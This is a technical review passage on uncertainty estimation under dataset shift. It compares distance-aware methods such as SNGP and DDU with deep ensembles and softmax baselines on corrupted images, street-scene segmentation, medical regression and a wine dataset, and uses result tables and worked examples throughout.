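Dataset shift tests uncertainty differently from OOD detection because the altered inputs still have correct answers. An OOD detector only has to recognise that an input is unfamiliar, so it can do well without using the classifier's predictions. Under dataset shift, the uncertainty has to track the classifier's errors, and the classifier may get many unfamiliar-looking inputs right.

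Suppose a classifier labels 48 of 50 clear photographs correctly and 35 of 50 foggy ones. A score that is 1 for every foggy photograph and 0 for every clear one detects fog with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.73, counting ties as half, because errors are more common in fog. Among the foggy photographs alone, its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5, so the score can't help a user decide which of those 50 answers to check.

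Most tests use artificially corrupted copies of standard test images, which keep their original labels. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C applies similar corruptions to ImageNet photographs. The main studies of distance-aware methods under shift date from 2021 to 2023.

### SNGP on corrupted images

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE on clean and corrupted images for an ordinary network, SNGP and an ensemble of ten ordinary networks.

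| Images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, SNGP | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, ordinary | ECE, SNGP | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 95.8% | 95.7% | 96.4% | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 79.0% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 0.153 | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 80.4% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 0.107 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 55.0% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 0.258 | 0.060 | 0.146 |
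| ImageNet, clean | 76.2% | 76.1% | 77.9% | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 40.5% | 41.1% | 44.9% | 0.103 | 0.045 | 0.047 |

Corruption made every model less accurate and worse calibrated. SNGP was about as well calibrated as the ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the differences are within the variation between runs, and much better calibrated on corrupted CIFAR-100. If the calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-100 is entirely due to overconfidence, the ensemble's average confidence was about 72% with an accuracy of 57.6%, and SNGP's was about 61% with an accuracy of 55.3%.

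SNGP's accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary network's on all six sets of images, while the ensemble improved on the ordinary network by up to 4.4 points. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the ensemble was 44.9% accurate and SNGP 41.1%. This difference is expected because SNGP relies on one set of features, and its variance is shared across classes, so it can't change which class is most probable. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which can cancel some of their individual mistakes.

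Log loss depends on both accuracy and calibration. On corrupted images, SNGP had a lower loss than the ensemble on CIFAR-10 (0.745 against 0.768) and CIFAR-100 (1.919 against 2.078). It had a higher loss on ImageNet (3.03 against 2.82), where the ensemble's lead in accuracy was largest.

Nearly all of SNGP's improvement in calibration came from the GP head. On corrupted CIFAR-100, ECE was 0.268 with spectral normalization alone and 0.059 with the GP head alone. On the text and DNA tasks, which had no corrupted versions, the ensemble was again more accurate (97.5% against 96.6% on CLINC, and 87.2% against 85.7% on DNA). The differences in ECE on these tasks were within the variation between runs.

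On corrupted CIFAR-10, data augmentation had a much larger effect than either method. AugMix raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 79.0% to 87.5% and lowered its ECE from 0.153 to 0.035, making it more accurate and better calibrated than the ensemble trained without AugMix. SNGP with AugMix reached 87.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.026. On corrupted CIFAR-100, AugMix raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 55.0% to 66.4%, well above the ensemble's 57.6%, but lowered its ECE only to 0.131, compared with 0.060 for SNGP without AugMix. Liu and colleagues note that the corrupted CIFAR images lie close to the augmented training images, so the benefit may be smaller for shifts that don't resemble the augmentation.

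### How much of the gain is temperature scaling?

SNGP may have had a calibration step that the ordinary networks and ensembles lacked, which would confound the comparison of their calibration. Liu and colleagues tuned SNGP's kernel amplitude, which acts much like a temperature, on held-out data. They mention no such step for the other models in their descriptions of the baselines and model settings.

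Mukhoti and colleagues report ECE after temperature scaling, which makes for a fairer comparison on clean images. Their ensembles had five members.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, SNGP | CIFAR-10, ensemble | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, SNGP | CIFAR-100, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 0.0085 | 0.0180 | 0.0076 | 0.0462 | 0.0433 | 0.0332 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0097 | 0.0101 | 0.0165 | 0.0432 | 0.0768 | 0.0354 |
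| ResNet-110 | 0.0102 | 0.0104 | 0.0157 | 0.0393 | 0.0643 | 0.0367 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.0110 | 0.0108 | 0.0107 | 0.0411 | 0.0673 | 0.0481 |

In Mukhoti and colleagues' comparison, SNGP loses almost all of its calibration advantage over an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was twice the ordinary network's with the Wide ResNet and about the same with the other three architectures. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was slightly lower with the Wide ResNet and clearly higher with the other three. The settings may explain part of that deficit, because the comparison used the published SNGP settings for every architecture, and SNGP was also less accurate than the ordinary network with two of those three architectures.

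The Wide ResNet results can also be compared with those of Liu and colleagues, who used the same architecture. SNGP's ECE on clean CIFAR-10 was nearly the same in both studies, at 0.017 and 0.018. The ordinary network's ECE was 0.028 in one study and 0.0085 in the other, although its accuracy hardly differed. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network's ECE was 0.107 and 0.046. The training procedures were not identical, but temperature scaling is the most obvious explanation for such large gaps.

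Neither study reports the ECE of a temperature-scaled ordinary network on corrupted images, where SNGP could have an advantage. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 1.5 divides the logits by 1.5 for every input, clear or foggy. SNGP's mean-field formula divides them by 1.18 if the variance is 1 and by 2.98 if it is 20, so it can lower confidence more on foggy images if the variance is higher for them.

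A low ECE on corrupted images does not show that the variance rises on them. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on clear images and 80% accurate on foggy ones, with a confidence of 95% on both. Lowering its confidence to 90% everywhere reduces the calibration error on foggy images from 0.15 to 0.10 and raises it on clear images from 0 to 0.05, but the classifier has become no better at recognising fog.

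Two checks would separate these effects. One is to temperature-scale the ordinary network and the ensemble on the held-out data used to tune SNGP's amplitude, then compare all three on corrupted images. The other is to replace SNGP's variance with its average over the held-out data, so that every input gets the same correction. If ECE on corrupted images stays the same, the distance-dependent part of the variance does not contribute to calibration.

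### Ranking errors on corrupted images

Postels and colleagues ran the broadest test of single-network methods under shift. Besides DUQ, SNGP and DDU, they tested three methods that try to keep features informative without preserving a particular distance:

- MIR trains the network to reconstruct its input and then fits Gaussians to the features.
- DCU uses contrastive training, also followed by Gaussians.
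- PostNet trains a flexible density model for each class together with the network.

For comparison they used the softmax entropy of an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout, and ensembles of ten networks.

Most of these methods produce a score rather than a probability, so ECE does not apply to them. Postels and colleagues instead measured how well each score ranks predictions by correctness. They call this calibration, but it is a weaker requirement, since a score can rank predictions perfectly when its numerical values are meaningless. One of their measures is the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones. The other is new, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC), and they compute it as follows:

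1. Sort the N predictions from least to most uncertain.
2. For each k from 1 to N, compute the accuracy of the k least uncertain predictions and divide it by the accuracy expected from a random order, which is the overall accuracy.
3. Average these ratios and subtract 1, so that a random order gets 0.
4. Divide by the result for a perfect order, in which all wrong predictions come last.

Suppose four of five predictions are right. If the wrong one is the most uncertain, the accuracies over the one, two, three, four and five most certain predictions are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.8. Their average is 0.96, which gives 0.96/0.8 − 1 = 0.20. The rAULC is this result divided by the result for the perfect order. This order is perfect, so its rAULC is 1. If the wrong prediction is the second most uncertain, the result is 0.1375 and the rAULC is 0.69. If it is the least uncertain, the rAULC is −1.6. Dividing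 by the perfect order's result is meant to reduce the advantage of more accurate models.

Postels and colleagues trained each method five times. For each of the 15 corruptions, they pooled the clean images with the corrupted images from all five severity levels and computed both measures. They then averaged the results over the corruptions.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, AUROC | CIFAR-10-C, rAULC | CIFAR-100-C, AUROC | CIFAR-100-C, rAULC |
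|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | did not converge | did not converge |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.603 |

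The ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout ranked errors best on both datasets. SNGP came next and was the only single-network method to beat softmax entropy on every measure. DDU came last by a wide margin.

Temperature scaling can't explain why SNGP ranks inputs better than softmax entropy does, because dividing all logits by one constant barely changes the order of the scores. The GP head therefore seems to add something more, but two other differences may contribute to SNGP's lead. SNGP was also more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images (90.3% against 88.2%), and the paper describes its score as the Dempster–Shafer score, which can improve an ordinary network's results too.

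The exact numbers warrant caution. The ordinary network's 88.2% is far below the roughly 96% that other studies reach on CIFAR-10, so these were weak networks. The architecture is given as a ResNet-50 in the main text but a ResNet-18 in the appendix. DUQ's gradient penalty for CIFAR-10 was set to zero because that value gave the lowest validation loss, so the DUQ result is for an unconstrained network with class centres.

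DDU also seems to have worked unusually badly in this implementation. On the standard OOD test with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it had an AUROC of only 0.663, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues got 0.948 with a ResNet-50. A better implementation might rank errors better too, but it probably would not close the whole gap, because Mucsányi and colleagues found in their 2024 ImageNet benchmark that a similar score, the Mahalanobis distance, could not separate right from wrong predictions even on ordinary photographs.

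### Street scenes, dusk and rain

Postels and colleagues then moved to semantic segmentation, which requires an uncertainty estimate for each pixel. For SNGP, they applied one GP head at every position in the image. For DDU and MIR, they fitted a single mixture of Gaussians to features from all positions and interpolated the resulting scores to full resolution. DUQ did not converge on this task. They left out DCU because its contrastive training requires very large batches, and PostNet because its training was unstable.

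One test used Cityscapes-C, a corrupted version of the Cityscapes street scenes. The other, CARLA-C, used images from a driving simulator, which lets researchers vary one condition at a time. The networks were trained on midday scenes in four simulated towns. At test time, the sun sank in small steps from directly overhead to 5° below the horizon, or rain increased in four steps. These changes are much closer to real driving conditions than added noise is, although the images are artificial.

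| Method | Cityscapes-C, AUROC | Cityscapes-C, rAULC | CARLA-C, AUROC | CARLA-C, rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

SNGP and the ensemble performed about equally well on both datasets. According to the paper's text, SNGP consistently outperformed softmax entropy, but its rAULC values on CARLA-C were very slightly lower. No method had a higher rAULC than softmax entropy on that dataset, which tests changes in light and weather. Monte Carlo dropout was clearly worse there, although it was the best method on the artificial corruptions of Cityscapes-C.

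DDU's uncertainty score failed on CARLA-C, where its rAULC was just below zero, so its density ranked pixels no better than chance. Its segmentation was only slightly worse than that of the other methods. On unshifted scenes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.408, compared with 0.410 to 0.428 for the others.

Pooling results across conditions can hide failures in the most extreme ones. With the sun at its lowest, the four models that Postels and colleagues compared visually all tended to label the whole sky as "building". The ordinary softmax network was the most confident in this mistake and uncertain mainly along the edges of objects. SNGP, MIR and Monte Carlo dropout assigned higher uncertainty to the mislabelled regions.

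### The strength of the constraint

If preserving distance improves uncertainty under shift, a stronger constraint should improve the ranking of errors, at least until it reduces accuracy. Postels and colleagues tested this by training small fully connected networks on handwritten digits with many regularization strengths. They rotated the test digits from 0° to 180° in steps of 20° and measured how regularization strength correlated with rAULC.

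| Method | Regularization | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | Spectral normalization | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | Reconstruction | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Stronger regularization clearly went with better ranking only in MIR. In DUQ, a stronger gradient penalty went with worse ranking, and spectral normalization had no consistent effect across SNGP and DDU.

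This is fairly weak evidence against distance preservation itself. The lower limit on distances depends on residual connections, and the description of the networks does not mention any. The test also goes beyond the usual definition of dataset shift, because a 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9 and its label no longer clearly applies.

### Why feature density detects a shift but ranks errors poorly

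Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU on CIFAR-10-C, with a very different outcome. DDU's density separated corrupted images from clean ones better than the softmax entropy of a single network or SNGP. The two findings are compatible because a network can still classify a corrupted image correctly.

Under dataset shift, feature density can be worse than softmax entropy at finding a classifier's errors. For example, a classifier might have two features and two equally common classes, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with variance 1 in both directions. The decision boundary is the vertical line halfway between the centres. If fog adds 4 to the vertical feature of every image, a typical foggy member of the second class lies at (3, 4), far from the boundary, and the classifier still labels it correctly. Its squared distance to the nearest class centre is 16. A clear but ambiguous image at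 (0, 0) has a squared distance of only 9, although the classifier has an even chance of being wrong about it. Feature density therefore ranks the foggy image as more uncertain, whereas softmax entropy gives the higher uncertainty to the ambiguous image, which is more likely to be misclassified.

Density has some use for finding errors, since severe corruption usually makes errors more common. However, density depends on everything the features represent about the input, including lighting and texture that may have no bearing on the label. Postels and colleagues give this as one reason for the poor results. A constraint that makes the extractor keep more such information could make the problem worse.

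They also offer a more theoretical explanation. A density model fitted to one network's features describes how the inputs vary but treats the network's weights as known, so it leaves out uncertainty about them. That is true, but it can't be the main cause, because the softmax entropy of an ordinary network also leaves out this uncertainty and ranked errors far better than DDU did. A more likely cause is that the density doesn't use the predicted class probabilities.

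Postels and colleagues scored DDU by density alone, whereas the full method switches to softmax entropy once the density is high enough. Using both scores avoids the ranking problem for familiar inputs but can still fail under dataset shift. If fog pushes every image below the density threshold, DDU rejects all of them, including the 70% that the classifier in the opening example gets right. If the threshold is low enough to accept them, the user has to rely on softmax entropy, which may be overconfident in fog.

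### Prediction intervals under real shifts

Artificial corruptions may not represent the changes in data that a model encounters after deployment. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested models that predict a number from an image, and four of their eight main datasets come from medicine. Each model outputs an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of test images for which the interval does contain it, and coverage below 90% means the model is overconfident.

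The study avoids the calibration confound in the SNGP comparison by correcting every method in the same way. The researchers ran each trained model on validation images, then moved both ends of every interval by the constant amount that made coverage exactly 90%. Any coverage shortfall on the test images is therefore due to the change in data, apart from sampling variation.

They compared five common methods, all based on a ResNet-34:

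- Conformal prediction adds a margin of fixed width to an ordinary prediction.
- Quantile regression predicts the two ends of the interval directly.
- A Gaussian model predicts a mean and a variance.
- An ordinary ensemble of five networks uses the variance of their predictions.
- A Gaussian ensemble of five adds the variance between the members' means to their average predicted variance.

For example, if two members of a Gaussian ensemble predict 90 and 110, each with a standard deviation of 5, the combined variance is 100 + 25 = 125. The 90% interval is then 100 ± 18.4 before correction.

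On synthetic microscope images with no shift, all five methods had coverage very close to 90%. The researchers then trained the models only on images with 50 to 150 cells and tested them on images with 1 to 200. The Gaussian ensemble's coverage fell to about 59%. With intermediate ranges, coverage fell steadily as the gap between training and test data grew.

The six real datasets gave these results:

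| Quantity to predict | Training images | Test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth of a region, from satellite images | Some African countries | Other African countries | 82–89% |
| Size of a brain tumour, from MRI slices | One group of scans | Other scans from the same collection | 82–89% |
| Volume of a heart chamber, from ultrasound | End of a contraction | Just before a contraction | 60–80% |
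| Size of a skin lesion | Austria | Australia | About 82% at best |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Two collections | A third, with different preparation and staining | Mostly 55–70% |
| Area of buildings, from aerial images | Two dense American cities | A more rural part of Europe | About 81% at best |

None of the five methods reached 90% coverage on any real dataset. The two ensembles did best overall, but their uncertainty estimates were still unreliable. Conformal prediction also failed because its mathematical guarantee of coverage assumes that validation and test images come from the same source.

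Gustafsson and colleagues also tested whether distance in feature space can identify cases where the intervals fail. They fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the training features and let the model abstain when a new image's density was too low. Another version used the average distance to the ten nearest training examples. They set both thresholds so that the model would abstain on 5% of the validation images. They did not use spectral normalization, so the experiment tests feature-based scores on an ordinary network rather than the full DDU method.

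These methods performed relatively well, but they too remained overconfident in many cases. Abstaining doesn't widen the intervals the model still outputs, so it can restore coverage only by removing most of the intervals that miss the true value. Suppose the intervals cover the true value for 600 of 1,000 test images, and the model abstains on 400 images, 250 of which have intervals that miss. Coverage among the rest rises from 60% to 75%, still well short of 90%, and 40% of the images get no prediction.

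Feature density does relatively well here but ranks errors poorly on CARLA-C. One likely reason is that this task is regression, while CARLA-C is classification. A regression model tends to make larger errors the farther it has to extrapolate, for example to images with more cells than it has ever seen, so distance from the training data helps predict its error. A classifier can still be right about an image far from its training data, as long as the change doesn't move the image across a decision boundary.

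## Whether distance awareness fixes the failures of ensembles

Liu and colleagues claim that distance awareness takes less computation than an ensemble and also repairs a fault that ensembles inherit from their members. Averaging the members' predictions does not remove a mistake they all make, or confidence they all have far from the training data, and adding members that behave the same way does not help.

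Averaging the predictions of an ensemble can't remove a failure that all its members share. This matters in practice only if members do fail alike, which can happen in two ways. Their feature extractors may discard the same information, or their output layers may extrapolate with the same confidence. In the distance-aware network, the constraint on the features is meant to fix the first fault and the GP head the second, so each needs its own evidence.

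### When averaging hides collapse

Member m of an ensemble computes g_m(h_m(x)), where h_m is its feature extractor and g_m its output layer. If h_m maps an unfamiliar input x* to the same features as a training input x′, the member gives both inputs the same output, whatever g_m is.

If all members map x* onto the same training input x′, the mutual information at x* is the same as at x′. Members that fit the training data well agree on x′, so the mutual information is close to zero, which wrongly indicates that x* is familiar. Members can also agree when they map x* onto different training inputs. For example, if each maps it onto a different training image of a dog, they all confidently label it a dog.

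Ensemble members can still disagree about x* if they collapse it onto different classes. Suppose every cat in the training set is grey and every dog is brown, so either shape or colour is enough to tell them apart. One member keeps only shape and another keeps only colour. For a brown cat, the first puts 99% on "cat" and the second puts 99% on "dog", which gives a mutual information of 0.92 bits. The ensemble therefore detects the brown cat, even though each member has collapsed it onto a training image. If both members had kept only colour, they would have agreed on "dog".

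The collapse also has to be nearly exact. In the earlier toy task, the label depends on x₁ and a network can drop x₂ without losing accuracy. Suppose two members have logit gaps of 3x₁ + 0.01x₂ and 3x₁ − 0.01x₂. On the training data, where x₂ is usually between −2 and 2, the second term changes the gap by at most about 0.02. At the input (1, 1000), the gaps are 13 and −7, so the members confidently choose opposite classes. If they had dropped x₂ completely, both would have assigned 95% probability to the same class.

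### How much members have in common

The claim therefore depends on how similarly the ensemble's members collapse inputs. The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022), which compares the input changes that different networks ignore. The experiment used pairs of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. The two networks in a pair did not necessarily ignore the same changes after ordinary training, but adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network, made them ignore similar changes in every layer. Training that deliberately makes networks insensitive to certain changes can thus increase the overlap in what they ignore.

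Two other studies found more structure shared across networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) reports that distances between examples are similar across networks trained from different random starts. These distances depend mainly on the directions in which features vary most, so two networks can have similar distances and still discard different details. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) trained 30 copies of each model and found a stable pattern in the average invariance of each layer, but two networks may discard different information even when they discard the same amount.

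None of these findings shows how often all members map an unfamiliar input onto the same class, which the argument needs to know. The ImageNet-O images, on which one ResNet-50 was confidently wrong, suggest that this rate can be high for some inputs. In tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, neither a single VGG-16's softmax entropy nor the ensembles' mutual information detected these images much better than guessing. Other networks should have been uncertain about the images or disagreed if the confidence were peculiar to the ResNet-50, so much of it evidently carried over to them. The tests do not show whether collapse or extrapolation caused it.

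Ensemble members can also share errors on familiar inputs. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, tested networks that replace slow engineering simulations. In one task, the networks predicted air pressure and friction over the surface of a car. They trained five networks on fastbacks, which are cars with a continuously sloping rear, and used the standard deviation of the five predictions as the uncertainty. On new fastbacks, the error of the average prediction was typically about three times the standard deviation.

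We can roughly model each member's error as b + d_m, where b is common to all members and the d_m are independent with standard deviation s. The spread of the predictions estimates s and does not depend on b. The squared error of the five-member average is about b² + s²/5. The measured ratio suggests that this equals (3.05s)², which would make b about 3.0s and roughly 90% of each member's squared error common to all five. The true share may differ, because the ratio varies over the car's surface.

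Tangsali and colleagues largely compensated for this by multiplying the standard deviations by a constant for each predicted quantity, which they chose using a separate set of fastbacks. The ensemble's 95% intervals then covered 95.4% of the values on the test fastbacks and 94.7% on estate cars, which have a very different rear. A GP head covered 91.1% on the estate cars. An ensemble's members can therefore share a large error and the ensemble can still give useful intervals after recalibration.

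### Confident extrapolation in two dimensions

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the other fault on two toy datasets, two moons and two ovals. The ovals are long, flat clusters that a straight line can separate. Each class has 500 training points, and a separate cluster of OOD points appears only at test time. The ensemble has ten networks, each of which expands the two inputs to 128 features and passes them through twelve residual layers.

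All methods classified the familiar points almost perfectly. The researchers plotted uncertainty across the plane as p(1 − p)/0.25, where p is the confidence. This score is 1 at a confidence of 50% and 0.04 at 99%. The ensemble was uncertain only near the decision boundary and assigned low uncertainty to the OOD cluster in both problems. SNGP was uncertain far from the data, much like an exact GP fitted to the raw inputs.

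Using mutual information would not have fixed the ensemble's failure, because mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so it is also low wherever the average prediction is confident.

Adding more members to an ensemble may not help. Suppose each member has a straight decision boundary through the same point, and the boundaries differ in direction by at most 20°. The members can then disagree only inside two opposite wedges of 20° each, which cover 11% of all directions. In the other 89%, every member chooses the same class and becomes more confident with distance. This is compatible with the one-dimensional experiment of Mukhoti and colleagues, whose ensemble disagreed inside a gap between training points, because networks can cross a gap in different ways even if they extrapolate alike beyond the outermost data.

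The softmax function also hides some disagreement between members. If two members have logit gaps of 25 and 35, both have a confidence of nearly 100%. In a regression task, predictions of 25 and 35 would visibly differ.

The toy problems show that this failure is possible, but not how common it is. They have two classes and one boundary, whereas ImageNet has 499,500 pairs of classes and so many more places where ensemble members can disagree. The ensemble would also have detected the OOD cluster if it had been near the boundary. And the setting suits SNGP, because straight-line distance is meaningful in the plane and the network doesn't have to reduce the dimension of its input.

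### Ensembles of SNGP networks

If distance awareness and ensembling fix different faults, combining them should work better than either alone. Liu and colleagues tested this by averaging the predictions of several SNGP networks trained from different random starts. The table gives the AUROC of one ordinary network and the gain from each change.

| Familiar and OOD data | Ordinary network | Gain from SNGP | Gain from an ordinary ensemble | Gain from an SNGP ensemble |
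|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.946 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.799 | 0.047 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| CLINC, known and unknown requests | 0.897 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.076 |
| DNA, known and unknown bacteria | 0.640 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.047 |

On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the gains from SNGP and from ensembling nearly add up. The SNGP ensemble's AUROC was 0.920, compared with 0.914 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.902 for one SNGP network. The improvement over the ordinary ensemble is small but well outside the variation between runs, and most of the total gain comes from ensembling. On CLINC, the two gains overlap almost completely, so the two methods seem to detect mostly the same requests. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the SNGP ensemble did no better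 than a single SNGP network.

Liu and colleagues conclude that ensembling does not correct weaknesses in its members' features, but their CIFAR-10 ablation doesn't support this. An ensemble with only the GP head had an AUROC of 0.970 on SVHN and 0.920 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.967 and 0.920 for the full SNGP ensemble, so the improvement over an ordinary ensemble came from the GP head. For models trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against SVHN, adding spectral normalization to the GP-head ensemble raised AUROC by 0.010, only slightly more than the variation between runs.

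The results for calibration are more mixed. This table gives ECE:

| Test data | One SNGP network | Ordinary ensemble | SNGP ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.042 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.060 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| ImageNet, clean | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
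| CLINC | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| DNA | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.049 |

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the SNGP ensemble had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.092 for the ordinary ensemble. An ensemble with the GP head but no spectral normalization had an ECE of 0.041, so the GP head alone was enough for this improvement. Some of the gain may come from tuning the kernel amplitude on held-out data.

On clean ImageNet photographs and DNA, the SNGP ensemble was worse calibrated than either a single SNGP network or an ordinary ensemble, probably because averaging made well-calibrated members underconfident. The confidence of an averaged prediction can't exceed the average confidence of the members. On ImageNet, a single SNGP network was 76.1% accurate and the ensemble was 78.1% accurate. If the members' average confidence matched their accuracy, the ensemble's confidence could average at most 76.1%,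 so its ECE would be at least 0.020. The same reasoning gives at least 0.025 for DNA. Ordinary members tend to be overconfident, so lowering their confidence somewhat improves calibration.

This problem is easier to fix than shared collapse. A user can recalibrate the averaged probabilities on held-out data, for example by using a temperature below 1 to raise confidence. Tuning each member separately and then averaging does not guarantee that the ensemble is calibrated.

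### Red and white wines at equal distance

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall and colleagues trained regression models on the chemical measurements of white wines, using target values they had generated so that they knew the true uncertainty. They then tested how well each model's epistemic uncertainty separated 1,500 red wines from 1,500 new white ones. SNGP with a noise output had an AUROC of 0.976, and the ensemble had 0.968. Mahalanobis distance computed on the raw measurements reached 0.982, so the task required little more than measuring how far red wines lie from white ones.

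To remove that shortcut, the researchers matched the wines by distance:

1. They computed the Mahalanobis distance of every test wine from the white training wines.
2. They divided all the test wines into 20 groups by distance.
3. In each group, they kept equal numbers of red and white wines, chosen at random.

On average, this left 134 wines of each colour, mostly unusual white wines and the red ones closest to the training data.

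| Uncertainty score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched wines |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Exact GP | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| Last-layer Laplace, unconstrained | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Last-layer Laplace, spectral normalization | 0.982 | 0.580 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Average distance to ten nearest examples | 0.981 | 0.567 |

After matching, the ensemble was clearly better than SNGP, which did no better than the plain distance measures. The remaining red wines contained much less sulfur dioxide than typical white wines and had both higher acidity and higher pH. These combinations were unusual even though the wines were no farther from the training data overall.

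The matched red wines really were more uncertain. When a GP generated the target values, the true variance was 1.36 times as high for the red wines as for the white ones. The ensemble's median uncertainty was 1.49 times as high, while SNGP's was only 0.85 times as high. In that setting, the ensemble separated the wines about as well as the true variance did, with an AUROC of 0.645 against 0.643. A classifier trained on examples of both colours reached 0.954, so the measurements contained much more information about colour than about uncertainty.

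Distance can sometimes detect such combinations. The true variance in that setting is a GP variance, which depends on kernel values between the new wine and the training wines, so a GP with the right kernel would have detected the rise. SNGP, with its learned features and fixed kernel, measured similarity differently. Reducing an input's position to a single overall distance loses still more information, because two wines can be equally far from the average in directions that affect the target very differently.

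SNGP was better than the ensemble at ranking familiar wines by uncertainty. Among white wines at similar distances, its uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true variance, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble. However, SNGP did not capture the increase for the red wines. Wizgall and colleagues caution that the experiment covers only one shift and that few wines remained after matching.

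The car study by Tangsali and colleagues provides similar evidence. The ensemble distinguished estate cars from the familiar fastbacks with an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.684 for the epistemic variance of a GP head. Both were close to chance on notchbacks, whose overall shape is more like a fastback's. In another task, the GP head detected airflow at angles outside the training range with an AUROC of 0.914. A plausible explanation is that distance works well when one known quantity leaves its usual range and less well when the shape itself is new. However, the angle test did not include an ensemble, and the description of the GP model does not mention spectral normalization.

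### Faults repaired and faults introduced

The evidence that distance awareness fixes the failures of ensembles is strongest for extrapolation. A GP head can lower confidence far from the data in directions where every member of an ordinary ensemble would be confident, and it can do this in a single network or in an ensemble. The benefit on real images is still uncertain, because it depends on which study's ordinary ensemble is used for comparison.

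The evidence that distance awareness repairs shared collapse is much weaker. In the wine experiment, spectral normalization improved last-layer Laplace both before and after matching, so it can recover information that one network would have lost. But the experiment does not show that every ensemble member had lost the same information. On CIFAR-10, spectral normalization made almost no difference to the SNGP ensemble, so either shared collapse was rare there or spectral normalization could not fix it.

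A single distance-aware network also has no other members to compare its predictions with, whereas an ensemble misses an unfamiliar input only if its members fail in compatible ways. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested how well an earlier GP classifier could distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN. With an unconstrained VGG-19 as the feature extractor, the classifier was 93.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC for detecting SVHN was 0.498, no better than guessing. With a constrained Wide ResNet, the AUROC was 0.959. The architectures differ, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement, but the first result shows that a distance-based score can fail completely even when accuracy is high.

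Distance-based scores introduce faults that do not come from the members of an ensemble. They can reject a foggy photograph that the classifier labels correctly, and a head built on random Fourier features can lose its variance as the training set grows.

Another possible fix is to train the members to disagree. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* that networks with different weights can make the same predictions. For example, reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its output. They therefore add a training term that pushes the members' predictions apart on chosen inputs. The term uses the similarity exp(−d/ν), where d is the distance between two members' predictions and ν sets the scale.

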